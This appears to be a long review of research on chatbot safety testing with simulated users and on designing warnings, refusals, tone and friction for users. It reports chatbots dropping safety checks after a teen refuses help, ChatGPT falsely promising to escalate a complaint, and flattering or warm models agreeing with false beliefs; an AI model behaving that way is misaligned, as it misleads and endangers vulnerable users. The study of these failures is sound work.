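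With these variations, the 106 scenarios became 983. The researchers ran them on 18 chatbots, with and without a teen-aware system prompt (instructions a developer gives a chatbot before a conversation starts). In the prompt, they stated that the user was 13 to 17, told the chatbot to put safety first, and warned it against romantic role-play and emotional dependence. The tests produced 32,555 conversations.

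| Criterion | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt helped every chatbot, but mostly with behaviour that it mentioned. It didn't help with indirect signs of suicide risk, where the chatbot has to notice something the teenager hasn't said outright. Some of the improvement was partial. On emotional dependence, the share of replies that only partly met the criterion rose from 42% to 67%. Because the prompt both revealed the user's age and gave safety instructions, the test can't show which of these caused the improvement. A company that doesn't know a user's age may not get the same result.

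The researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions, so the 43.3% is not the share of conversations that went wrong. In the conversations that compared accepting help with declining it, the failure rate without the prompt was 20% to 24%. Counting the worst version makes sense for finding dangerous behaviour, but it overstates how often such behaviour occurs.

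The matched copies are more informative. When the teenager pushed back against a limit, failures without the prompt rose by 11.8 percentage points on diagnosing mental illness and 9.7 points on medication advice. With the prompt, they still rose by 9.9 and 7.7 points. Some chatbots also produced written reasoning before each reply. When this reasoning described a risk but included a plan to skip or delay a necessary step, the explanation was almost always that the teenager had refused help. Developers can address this directly by training the chatbot to keep checking on someone who has refused help.

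The evidence that these conversations are realistic is limited. Four clinicians compared two candidate simulators and gave Terra 12 ratings, seven of them "very realistic" and five "mostly realistic", but no adolescents checked the messages. The judge matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but this overstates its reliability because most of these cases concerned whether a criterion applied at all. On the 58 cases where the clinicians had to grade a reply, agreement corrected for chance was 0.66.

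### VERA-MH

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) focuses on suicide risk. A model plays 100 characters, of whom 30 are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. They differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and how openly they talk about suicide. Clinicians checked the characters. The researchers recommend two conversations per character, of up to 30 turns each.

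The judge grades each conversation on whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the person towards human help, is supportive, and is honest about the limits of AI. It answers up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes-or-no, starting with the most serious failures. If the chatbot has failed in the way a question describes, the judge records the failure and moves to the next of the five areas. Belli and colleagues first gave the judge all the criteria at once and found its ratings impossible to explain. With separate questions, a developer can see which answer lowered the score. The judge agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, with a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.77.

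The early simulated users would have made a poor test because they wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers changed the instructions and told the simulated users to leave if they no longer expected anything useful from the chatbot. Many then left in apparent frustration.

It is harder to control how openly the simulated users disclose their suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a validation study of the same test, clinicians rated the simulated conversations. They found the users mostly realistic, and the level of risk usually matched the instructions. The users' openness about that risk matched exactly in only a minority of cases, although most mismatches were by a single category. People who barely hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, so a test that can't reliably simulate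 them may miss its most important cases.

Belli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what a "realistic" conversation should be compared with. Clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, but people tend to be more direct with chatbots. The characters reflect the United States, and the test exists only in English. A developer could also train a model to do well with the 100 published characters. Most of the researchers work at Spring Health, which sells mental health care and so has a commercial interest in what counts as safe, though anyone can inspect the code and criteria.

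VERA-MH starts every conversation afresh, so it can't detect a decline over several weeks. It scores only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or referrals to a human reviewer. A product could be safer than its score suggests because of these features, or less safe because they don't work.

### From simulated failures to claims about people

A simulated conversation can prove that a model is capable of a bad reply. If a chatbot tells a simulated 14-year-old how to hide self-harm from her parents, the reply is unacceptable even if the simulation was unconvincing. Finding such replies is the most valuable use of simulation, and it needs little evidence of realism beyond a clinician's opinion that someone could plausibly write those messages.

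Giving every model the same simulated users removes some of the error from comparisons between models, but they will still be biased if the simulator's faults favour one model. For example, if the simulated users volunteer everything a chatbot needs to know, the test won't show the advantage of a chatbot that asks good questions over one that never asks.

No simulation can show how a conversation affects a person, because a simulated user has no sleep or friendships for it to disrupt. If a simulated user writes that it feels less lonely, that is a prediction of what a person might write, and the studies of ratings suggest that the prediction will be too positive. Simulated changes of opinion, and simulated decisions to follow advice or call a helpline, are also predictions.

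A team that wants to use simulated users could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the claim that the test has to support, and whether it concerns the model's replies or the people who read them. If it concerns people, simulation can only be a first step.
2. Simulate widely to find failures. Use at least two simulators from different companies, vary how much the user reveals and how they respond to a refusal, and have a clinician read the worst conversations. This is affordable, since Belli and colleagues estimate that one full run of VERA-MH costs about $220.
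3. Check the simulators against real users. Cut real conversations off partway, have the simulator write the next message, and compare it with what the person wrote. For a sensitive topic, adults who have recovered from the problem could review the simulated messages, and teenagers could review those on milder topics with a parent's permission.
4. Run a sample of the test with real people wherever the risk is low enough, using the same tasks and the same judge. Sixty conversations without a failure would not show that failures are rare, because a failure that occurs in 5% of conversations has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 60. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300.
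5. Report the simulated and human results separately, and say which claims rest on which.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model sometimes gives a dangerous reply | One simulated conversation, confirmed by a clinician |
| Model A fails less often than model B | The same simulated users for both, with the order unchanged under a second simulator |
| Failures occur in a given share of real conversations | A random sample of real conversations |
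| A safeguard leaves teenagers better off | A study of teenagers who have the safeguard and teenagers who don't |

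## Designing warnings, reminders and statements of uncertainty

When a test reveals a harm, the easiest safeguard to add is usually an on-screen notice. A company can write "AI can make mistakes" and show it to every user the next day, without retraining the model. Legislators like such notices too, perhaps because it is easy to check whether a company displays them, though it is much harder to find out whether they change what people do.

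A warning works only if people notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. If 80% of the people who reach each step complete it, only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) follow the warning. Making the text bigger helps people notice the warning but does little to help them understand it, believe it or act on it.

People are less likely to notice a warning that they see repeatedly. This is an example of habituation, in which a response fades as its stimulus is repeated, as when people stop hearing a clock tick. Richard Thompson and William Spencer described its main features in *Psychological Review* in 1966. The response fades faster when the stimulus is more frequent, and recovers when the stimulus stops for a while. Their evidence came largely from animal reflexes, so it is only weak evidence about chat windows, but it suggests that putting the same notice under every answer is a poor way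 to get it noticed.

People may also understand a warning and still resist it. Jack Brehm named this reactance in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). When people feel someone is taking away a freedom, they value that freedom more and may do the opposite of what they were told. Someone who is fond of a chatbot could easily react this way to a message telling them to rely on it less.

Asking people whether a warning influenced them is a poor way to find out. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short pieces of advice with a disclaimer in small text, in bold text, in a banner at the top, or with no disclaimer. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average rating was 3.40 for the bold disclaimer and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Todkar found no significant effect of placement and sees signs that people ignore banners, but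 people also reported being influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, so their ratings are weak evidence of how the real disclaimers affected them.

### What New York and California require

New York and California now require companion chatbots to tell some or all users that they are not talking to a human. New York's rule is section 1702 of its General Business Law, published as the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). California's is SB 243, whose duties are set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

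| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | Every user of an AI companion | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, and every user the company knows is a minor |
| When | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours while it continues | For known minors, at least every three hours while an interaction continues |
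| What the notice says | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is artificial and not human, and for known minors, a reminder to take a break |

California law does not require companion chatbots to remind adults that they are talking to software if they plainly know it already. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required reminders every three hours for all users.

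Teams should work from the statutes, because summaries can be wrong. In *Ask the expert*, a Michigan State University interview, Higley (2026) quotes New York's law as requiring a statement that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", but those words do not appear in Section 1702.

The simplest argument for these laws is that some users might think they are talking to a person. Bores, a New York lawmaker, makes a subtler one in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, but thinks they gradually start treating it as a person with feelings anyway, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". On this view, the notice reminds users of something they know but have stopped thinking about.

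### The argument that reminders could do harm

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University criticized these reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their case. They think reminders may be useful in some contexts, but give three arguments against assuming that reminders protect people who have sought out a chatbot for company.

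They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and become attached anyway. Several studies support this. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) collected forum posts in which people described turning to AI in place of human connection. One user warned another not to "get hooked on AI", and so took for granted that the other knew they were talking to an AI. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks users are deceived, but a weaker one to Bores, who never claimed that they were. People can know in general that a chatbot is an AI and still lose sight of it during a late-night conversation.

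They also argue that knowing a chatbot isn't human may deepen people's attachment to it. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. Some research supports each of these claims. Inferring that reminders would make people confide more is a much bigger step, since the users in question already know that the chatbot isn't human and have presumably taken that into account.

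Their third argument is that reminders could cause distress. Some people are comforted by a chatbot but saddened that it is one, and a notice could bring on that thought at a bad moment. One companion user studied by Nguyen and colleagues wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as if there was no one else. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, someone might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, and they mention a young person who died by suicide after expressing such a wish in a final message. That death shows that the wish can occur, but not that a reminder caused the wish or would have strengthened it. Campos-Castillo says in the interview with Higley that outside stress may explain both the wish and the heavy use of chatbots.

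They have shown that attached users know the truth and that it sometimes hurts them, but they only infer that reminders will fail or do harm. They are fairly open about this, and call finding the best way to remind people a "critical research priority".

### The nearest experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to get repeated reminders or none. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it tested a label shown only once. Students exchanged answers to increasingly personal questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. Either a language model or other students had written the partner's answers beforehand. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written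 the answers. The participants then chose from nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner.

Among the 334 people in the main comparison, final closeness averaged 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label. Closeness grew during the conversation in both groups, by 1.03 points with the AI label and 1.21 with the human one. Subtracting this growth from the final scores suggests that about 0.27 of the 0.45-point gap existed before the personal questions began. The AI label seems to have made people feel less close at the start more than it slowed the growth that Bores hopes to interrupt, so the gap supports the laws less than it first appears to.

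The experiment gives little support to the worry about confiding either. Words about themselves, their feelings and their relationships made up 34.1% of what people wrote, whichever label they saw. Those who believed they were writing to an AI wrote slightly less (182 words against 198). However, everyone answered the same set questions, which left little room to decide how much to confide.

None of the participants was attached to a chatbot, and the researchers excluded people with mental health problems. They also compared people who believed their partner was human with people who didn't, whereas a companion user who gets a reminder already believed they were talking to a chatbot. The result is decent evidence for telling people at the start that they are talking to a chatbot, particularly if they might be fooled, but almost no evidence about telling them again three hours later. *The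 Rise of AI Companions* recommends saying explicitly that a chatbot is not a person and has no feelings, but that study surveyed users and didn't test the advice.

The content of the reminder may matter less than its supporters and critics think, because many harmful beliefs have nothing to do with whether the chatbot is human. If Allan Brooks had seen a notice every three hours during his 300 hours with ChatGPT, he would have been reminded about 100 times that ChatGPT was not a person, but his mistake was about the mathematics.

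A company in New York has to show the reminder regardless of the evidence. Laestadius wants to know when reminders "should be paused", but section 1702 makes no exception for a user in crisis. It sets only a minimum frequency, so a company could show the reminder early, during a lull or a light conversation, instead of letting the three hours run out while someone is describing a bereavement. That seems a sensible precaution with no drawback.

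### Break reminders

There also seems to be no experiment showing whether a chatbot's break reminders get people to stop, sleep more or see their friends. The main problem with these reminders may be their timing. The average participant in the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for about two and a half hours in total, so most people will never see a notice that appears after three hours of continuous use. Those who do are extreme users, who may be the least able to stop when asked. A reminder triggered by late-night use or the number of visits in a day would also reach people who make many short visits, like those who felt dependent on AI in the survey by Milton and colleagues.

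Designers have proposed interruptions that are harder to ignore. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists one that gradually obscures the screen after long unintended use, which gives people time to finish, and another that makes them do something before they can continue. People will probably notice these more, but they are also more likely to provoke reactance. A screen that fades while someone is asking for help with suicidal thoughts would be dangerous.

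A company could easily overestimate how well its break reminders work. Suppose 30% of users who have been chatting for three hours leave within ten minutes of seeing one. Many of them might have left anyway, so the company needs to know how many similar users leave at the same point without a reminder, and how many of those who leave come back half an hour later. California puts "take a break" and "this is not a human" in the same notice, so if minors who see it fare better or worse, researchers won't be able to tell which message was responsible.

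### Notices that AI makes mistakes

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When the researchers asked people to highlight helpful and unhelpful words in sample notices, people disliked general statements that AI can be wrong. They preferred instructions, such as to double-check the results, though some wanted to know how to do that.

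Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI's answers at least some of the time. People probably exaggerate how often they check. About 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, but this will not catch a well-written mistake on an unfamiliar subject.

These are preferences, which the studies of sycophancy gave good reason to distrust. Kelley and colleagues also found that people liked reading that AI is constantly improving, and they suggest telling users this. This could easily backfire as a safeguard, because it gives people a reason to check AI's answers less.

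There is one good experiment on behaviour. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars, in which they had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. People answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for much of the advice to be wrong. One group saw the plain advice. Another saw it with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the model might not know the user's full situation. (The remaining two groups saw advice with its uncertain words highlighted, or advice that left out the final answer.)

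A warning that makes people ignore all advice is no use, so the researchers looked at cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer, and calculated

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed.

Suppose people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, a ratio of 1.5. A warning that lowers these shares to 45% and 30% leaves the ratio at 1.5, so it has made people more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. If the warning instead lowered only the share of bad advice they follow, to 30%, the ratio would rise to 2, and they would be better at telling the two apart.

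The disclaimer significantly raised the ratio on the logic questions, but neither of the other two kinds of help did, and none of the three worked on the jars. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve people's final accuracy on either task. Because the researchers tested three kinds of help on two tasks with several measures, the one good result might be due to chance. However, Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a similar disclaimer also made students rely less on wrong answers.

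Nobody in the experiment could do what the disclaimer asked, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that people couldn't look up. If the disclaimer helped, it was probably by making people think again about the logic, which would also explain why it didn't help with a question about a jar of jellybeans. Participants saw it at most four times in about ten minutes. The researchers expect a fixed notice to lose its effect as people get used to it, and suggest that it may suit new or occasional users best.

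### Labels on persuasive messages

People can believe a warning, such as a label saying that AI wrote a message, without it changing how they respond. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment at Stanford in which people read a message about a public policy. The message was labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a person, or not labelled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

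People noticed, understood and believed the label, but did nothing differently. This fits the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which advice swayed people just as much when they thought an AI had written it. That may be reasonable, since knowing who wrote a sound argument is no reason to reject it. People may want to know for other reasons, and the researchers accept that labels would improve transparency. But a company shouldn't count an AI label as protection against manipulation. If the danger is that a message leaves out half the facts, a notice that points people to the other half is more likely to help.

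In an experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, people did feel less close to a partner when told it was an AI. A label can evidently affect one outcome and not another, so a team has to test whether it reduces the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Saying how sure the model is

Unlike a fixed notice, which is the same for the model's best and worst answers, a statement of uncertainty can vary with the answer. This should make it more informative, and users will probably take longer to start ignoring it.

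Bo and colleagues tried to show uncertainty by highlighting the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability as it wrote. Of the three interventions they tested, this had the least effect on reliance, and it made people think worse of the advice. One reason may be that the probability of a word is a poor measure of doubt about a fact. For example, a model can assign a low probability to "big" only because "large" would fit equally well, which doesn't matter to the reader.

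Telling people in plain words that an answer is uncertain seems to help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and others had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. People still accepted some of the wrong answers.

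A model should express doubt where it is most likely to be wrong. Suppose it gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. If it expresses doubt about all 100, the doubt is just another standing notice. If it expresses doubt about 20, including 8 of the wrong ones, then 40% of the doubtful answers are wrong and only 2.5% of the others are, so readers can use the doubt to decide which answers to check. But they will also trust the other 80 answers more, which makes the two mistakes among them harder to catch. A team can measure how well a model's expressions of doubt match its errors without recruiting participants, and should do so before it pays for a study of how people respond. Changing when a model expresses doubt usually requires changing the model's behaviour, not just the interface.

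Giving people something to check may help as much as telling them to be careful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made participants rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, which are easy to add, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

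### One warning, revised

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with back pain to take ibuprofen. The product already has a notice, and a team wants to improve it.

1. *"AI can make mistakes."* This is the existing notice, which appears under every answer. Most people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues already knew it and didn't find it helpful, and it gives them nothing to do.

2. *"You must verify all medical information with a qualified professional."* There is now an instruction, which the same people preferred, and the only notice that improved reliance in the experiment by Bo and colleagues also told people to verify. But this one sounds like an order, so it risks reactance, and hardly anyone will book an appointment over a painkiller.

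3. *"Before you take ibuprofen, ask a pharmacist or read the section on other medicines in this leaflet."* The order has gone, and the warning answers the people who asked how to check. It also links to a source, because Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

4. *"I don't know what other medicines you take, and ibuprofen isn't safe with some of them. Before you take it, ask a pharmacist or read the section on other medicines in this leaflet."* The warning now gives a reason. It states the doubt in the first person, which worked better than the impersonal version in the 2024 experiment. It also names the missing information, because people in the Oxford medical trial often left out details that the model needed. (If the chatbot can ask about other medicines before it recommends anything, that would be better still.)

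5. The wording stays the same, but the warning appears only when an answer recommends a medicine. Thompson and Spencer's work on habituation suggests that people will go on noticing it for longer if they see it less often.

The team still has to choose where to put the warning and whether to make it bold. Todkar's experiment is too weak to settle either question, so plain text beside the recommendation will do until there is better evidence. The warning has also grown from 4 words to 33, and nobody has tested whether people will read all of it.

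## Designing refusals, tone and pauses for approval

A warning beside the advice to take ibuprofen doesn't change the advice, and the reader can ignore the warning. A team that wants more protection can have the model refuse, say less or use a different tone. The team can also make the user stop to think or give permission before the model goes ahead. People get round these safeguards too, by rewording the request, trying another chatbot or clicking "approve" without reading.

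### Flat refusals, redirections and partial answers

A chatbot that won't fully answer a question can refuse flatly ("I can't answer that"), refuse and explain why, redirect the person to something related, or give general information without the risky details. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared all four with a full answer. They gave 480 people neutral-sounding questions, such as a request for classic jokes, and asked them to imagine either a harmless motive (a coffee-table book) or a harmful one (jokes to turn against a group). Each person rated eight replies written beforehand by GPT-4o.

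People liked full answers best and flat refusals least. A partial answer lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did, and the other two responses fell in between. The motive people imagined hardly affected their ratings overall, so even those pretending to want something harmful preferred to get it. A team can use ratings like these to choose how to refuse a request, but not to decide whether to refuse it.

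Zheng and colleagues defined partial answers as deliberately vague replies that seem cooperative and never mention refusing, so people may have liked them because they didn't notice that anything was missing. This hardly matters when someone asks for a joke, but a person who asks about mixing two medicines could mistake a vague answer for a complete one.

OpenAI trains its models to be more open about what they leave out. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method it used for GPT-5. During training, one model scores each reply for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and

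reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a dangerous full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a reply that declines the dangerous part but suggests a safer route scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the reply that suggests a safer route. When Yuan and colleagues asked how to set off a firework charge from a distance, the older model o3 gave full details for one wording but refused another request for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the figures but pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

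OpenAI compared a model trained to refuse with one trained using the new method. The two were meant to differ only in their training. Outside reviewers read both models' replies to 2,000 real prompts about illegal behaviour. They judged 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The reviewers hadn't written the prompts, so their ratings don't show how the people who did would have reacted. OpenAI's automated helpfulness scores are weaker evidence, because the scale gave every flat refusal the lowest mark.

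### Regular users and the wording of refusals

People who often encounter refusals may see them differently from people who rate only a few. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user said that gentle redirections feel kinder to newcomers but become "camouflage" for regular users. She had come to prefer flat refusals because "they're easy to identify". Only six interviewees were users, so her view may be unusual, but it is a reasonable objection to partial answers that hide what they omit.

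The reason a chatbot gives also affects how a refusal feels. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. About 70% of the refusals gave a moral reason, and only 6% cited the company's rules. Among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the share of refusals with an apology fell from over 90% in early 2024 to 4% or less by early 2026. Even on suicide and self-harm, around 40% of refusals described the request as wrong. Li and colleagues didn't test how users reacted, but one of Tang's interviewees said they felt ashamed when a chatbot called a topic inappropriate.

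The same interviewee liked a message from Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic", because it blamed the software. But the message is false if the company has banned the topic. ChatGPT's false promise to escalate Allan Brooks's complaint showed how badly a comforting falsehood about a product can turn out. "I can't discuss this here, but it's fine that you asked" would be just as kind, and it would be true in reply to most innocent questions.

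### Refusing because the model doesn't know

A model can also decline because it has no reliable answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people replies to 18 factual questions. Some replies were correct and some were false, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

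When there were two refusals, adding a short reason, such as having found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not significant. Refusing some questions also didn't make people trust the remaining answers more.

The researchers supplied the questions, and nobody lost anything by believing a false answer. Someone choosing a medicine might well prefer "I don't know" to a guess. Still, a company that trains or selects models on satisfaction ratings will tend to reward guessing, much as OpenAI's thumbs-up data helped reward flattery.

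### What people do after a refusal

It is hard to tell from ordinary logs whether refusals drive people away, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner anyway. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to compare people who happened to get a refusal with people who sent a very similar prompt and got an answer, checking whether each person sent another message.

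A refusal lowered the share of people who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points in 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that had enough data. The other six showed no clear effect. For one model, the drop was 21 points in a simple comparison but only 3 once Kireyev accounted for what people had asked. The models are old and many of the users were enthusiasts testing them, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current products.

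Users who continue a conversation after a refusal may still be pursuing the refused request. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of all messages after a refusal were blank, which made the model try again. Of the written messages, 78% repeated the request or pushed harder. Users who leave may have dropped a harmful plan or, like one of Tang's interviewees, switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. A team therefore has to look at what people do after a refusal as well as whether they stay.

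Repeating a refusal word for word seems a poor response to a user who persists. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how this leads to a dead end in which users either escalate or stop. It recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and offering a next step.

### IBM's study of softened answers

A company can have a second model rewrite a harmful reply before anyone reads it, instead of having the first model refuse. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) tested this at IBM with 57 employees of the same company. Participants first rated some rewritten replies without seeing the originals, then compared rewritten replies with the originals.

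People preferred the rewritten version in 66.8% of comparisons. They chose it 88% of the time when judging fairness and 63% when judging relevance, but only 51% when judging whether it had kept the original meaning. The topic mattered even more, with 98% choosing the rewrite on a question about moral values and 9% on one about patriotism. When asked whether Harvard or Stanford was more prestigious, the model gave a harmless reply that didn't answer the question, and some people preferred the original. People also gave lower ratings to rewrites with grammatical mistakes, sometimes judging them less fair.

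Native language, experience of working with AI and familiarity with annotation (labelling data for AI) did not significantly change the overall preference for rewritten replies. Native language did affect ratings of fairness, and annotation experience affected ratings of relevance, although only six participants had any such experience. The abstract's claim that all three factors significantly influenced the ratings is broader than the detailed results support.

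Candello and colleagues report that non-native English speakers were 85% less likely to choose the rewrite as fairer. If this is a difference in odds, the shares choosing it were about 96% for native speakers and 77% for non-native speakers. It can't be a difference in probability, because the overall figure of 88% would then be impossible. The analysis also seems to treat each person's several answers as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. It is still sensible to include non-native speakers when testing softened wording, because they may dislike the softening or miss it if it depends on nuance.

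### Warmth in a crisis and warmth every evening

A cold reply may end a conversation with someone who is suicidal and has told nobody else, but warm replies every evening can deepen a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues found. The chatbot often can't tell which of these people it is talking to.

In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell 17 chatbots about suicidal thoughts, then turn down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually still recommended it after ten. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner.

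Once the user had changed the subject, Gemini asked about their safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The Claude models asked in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, but they rarely suggested anyone else to talk to, so their persistence didn't amount to good care. Chatbots that were quicker to stop suggesting other help also tended to present themselves as the user's support. After the first refusal, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere".

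Only 2% of the replies that urged people to seek outside help asked what was stopping them. Tang's interviewees had reasons that a chatbot could have discussed. One feared that a crisis line would send the police, and another felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor. A professional suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use. Asking this seems better than repeating the phone number or giving up, but nobody has shown that it gets more people to seek help.

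OpenAI handles the choice differently in two of its sample replies. In one, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The answer might usefully reveal why the person avoids others, but the question also encourages them to keep chatting. The reply begins by saying that the model is "really glad" the person enjoys their talks, which Kirk and colleagues would class as relationship-seeking because it expresses an emotion about the user.

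The other reply, to the user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, ends by saying "Let's keep talking" and asking what frightens them most. This invitation is easier to defend because the user is terrified and may have nobody else awake to talk to.

A chatbot could reconcile the two aims by being warm about the person's situation but not about its relationship with them. For example, it could say "That sounds frightening, and I'd like to understand it", which shows attention without suggesting that it will miss the person. The distinction is plausible but untested, since the warm models in Kirk's trials were warm about both.

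Warmth can also make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer and more empathetic, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were especially likely to agree with a false belief when the user sounded sad, which is when agreement could do the most harm.

### When a familiar model changes

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was cold. Some had relied on GPT-4o for emotional support. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and soon made GPT-5 warmer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

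Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, and others saw it as a companion. Losing the choice of which model to use made both groups angrier. People who join a campaign are more upset than the average user, so the posts show what kinds of loss people felt but not how common those losses were.

Replacing a model with a safer one can hurt people who use it. One man told Tang and colleagues that it "felt like I was losing a friend" when a chatbot merely refused to continue a conversation. A company could give notice, let people save their conversations and run both models side by side for a while. But if the old model is harmful, as the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was, a long overlap prolongs the harm. In that case, the company could withdraw it quickly, explain why in plain words, and offer human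 support to people who say they are struggling.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Friction is any feature meant to make a product slower or harder to use. The best-known experiment on friction and overreliance, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates ChatGPT. In it, 199 people made decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

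Together, these measures reduced overreliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people who most need the measures may benefit least.

People understandably dislike this friction, because it takes time and effort on every question but helps only when the advice is wrong, and they often never learn that it was. Friction can also make results worse. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, so people who accept every answer get 90 right. If answering first helps them correct 5 of the 10 wrong answers but leads them to overrule 6 of the right ones, they get 89. If the model is right only 60 times, and people correct and overrule at the same rates, their score rises from 60 to 76. Friction makes most sense where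 the model is often wrong, or where one kind of mistake is very harmful.

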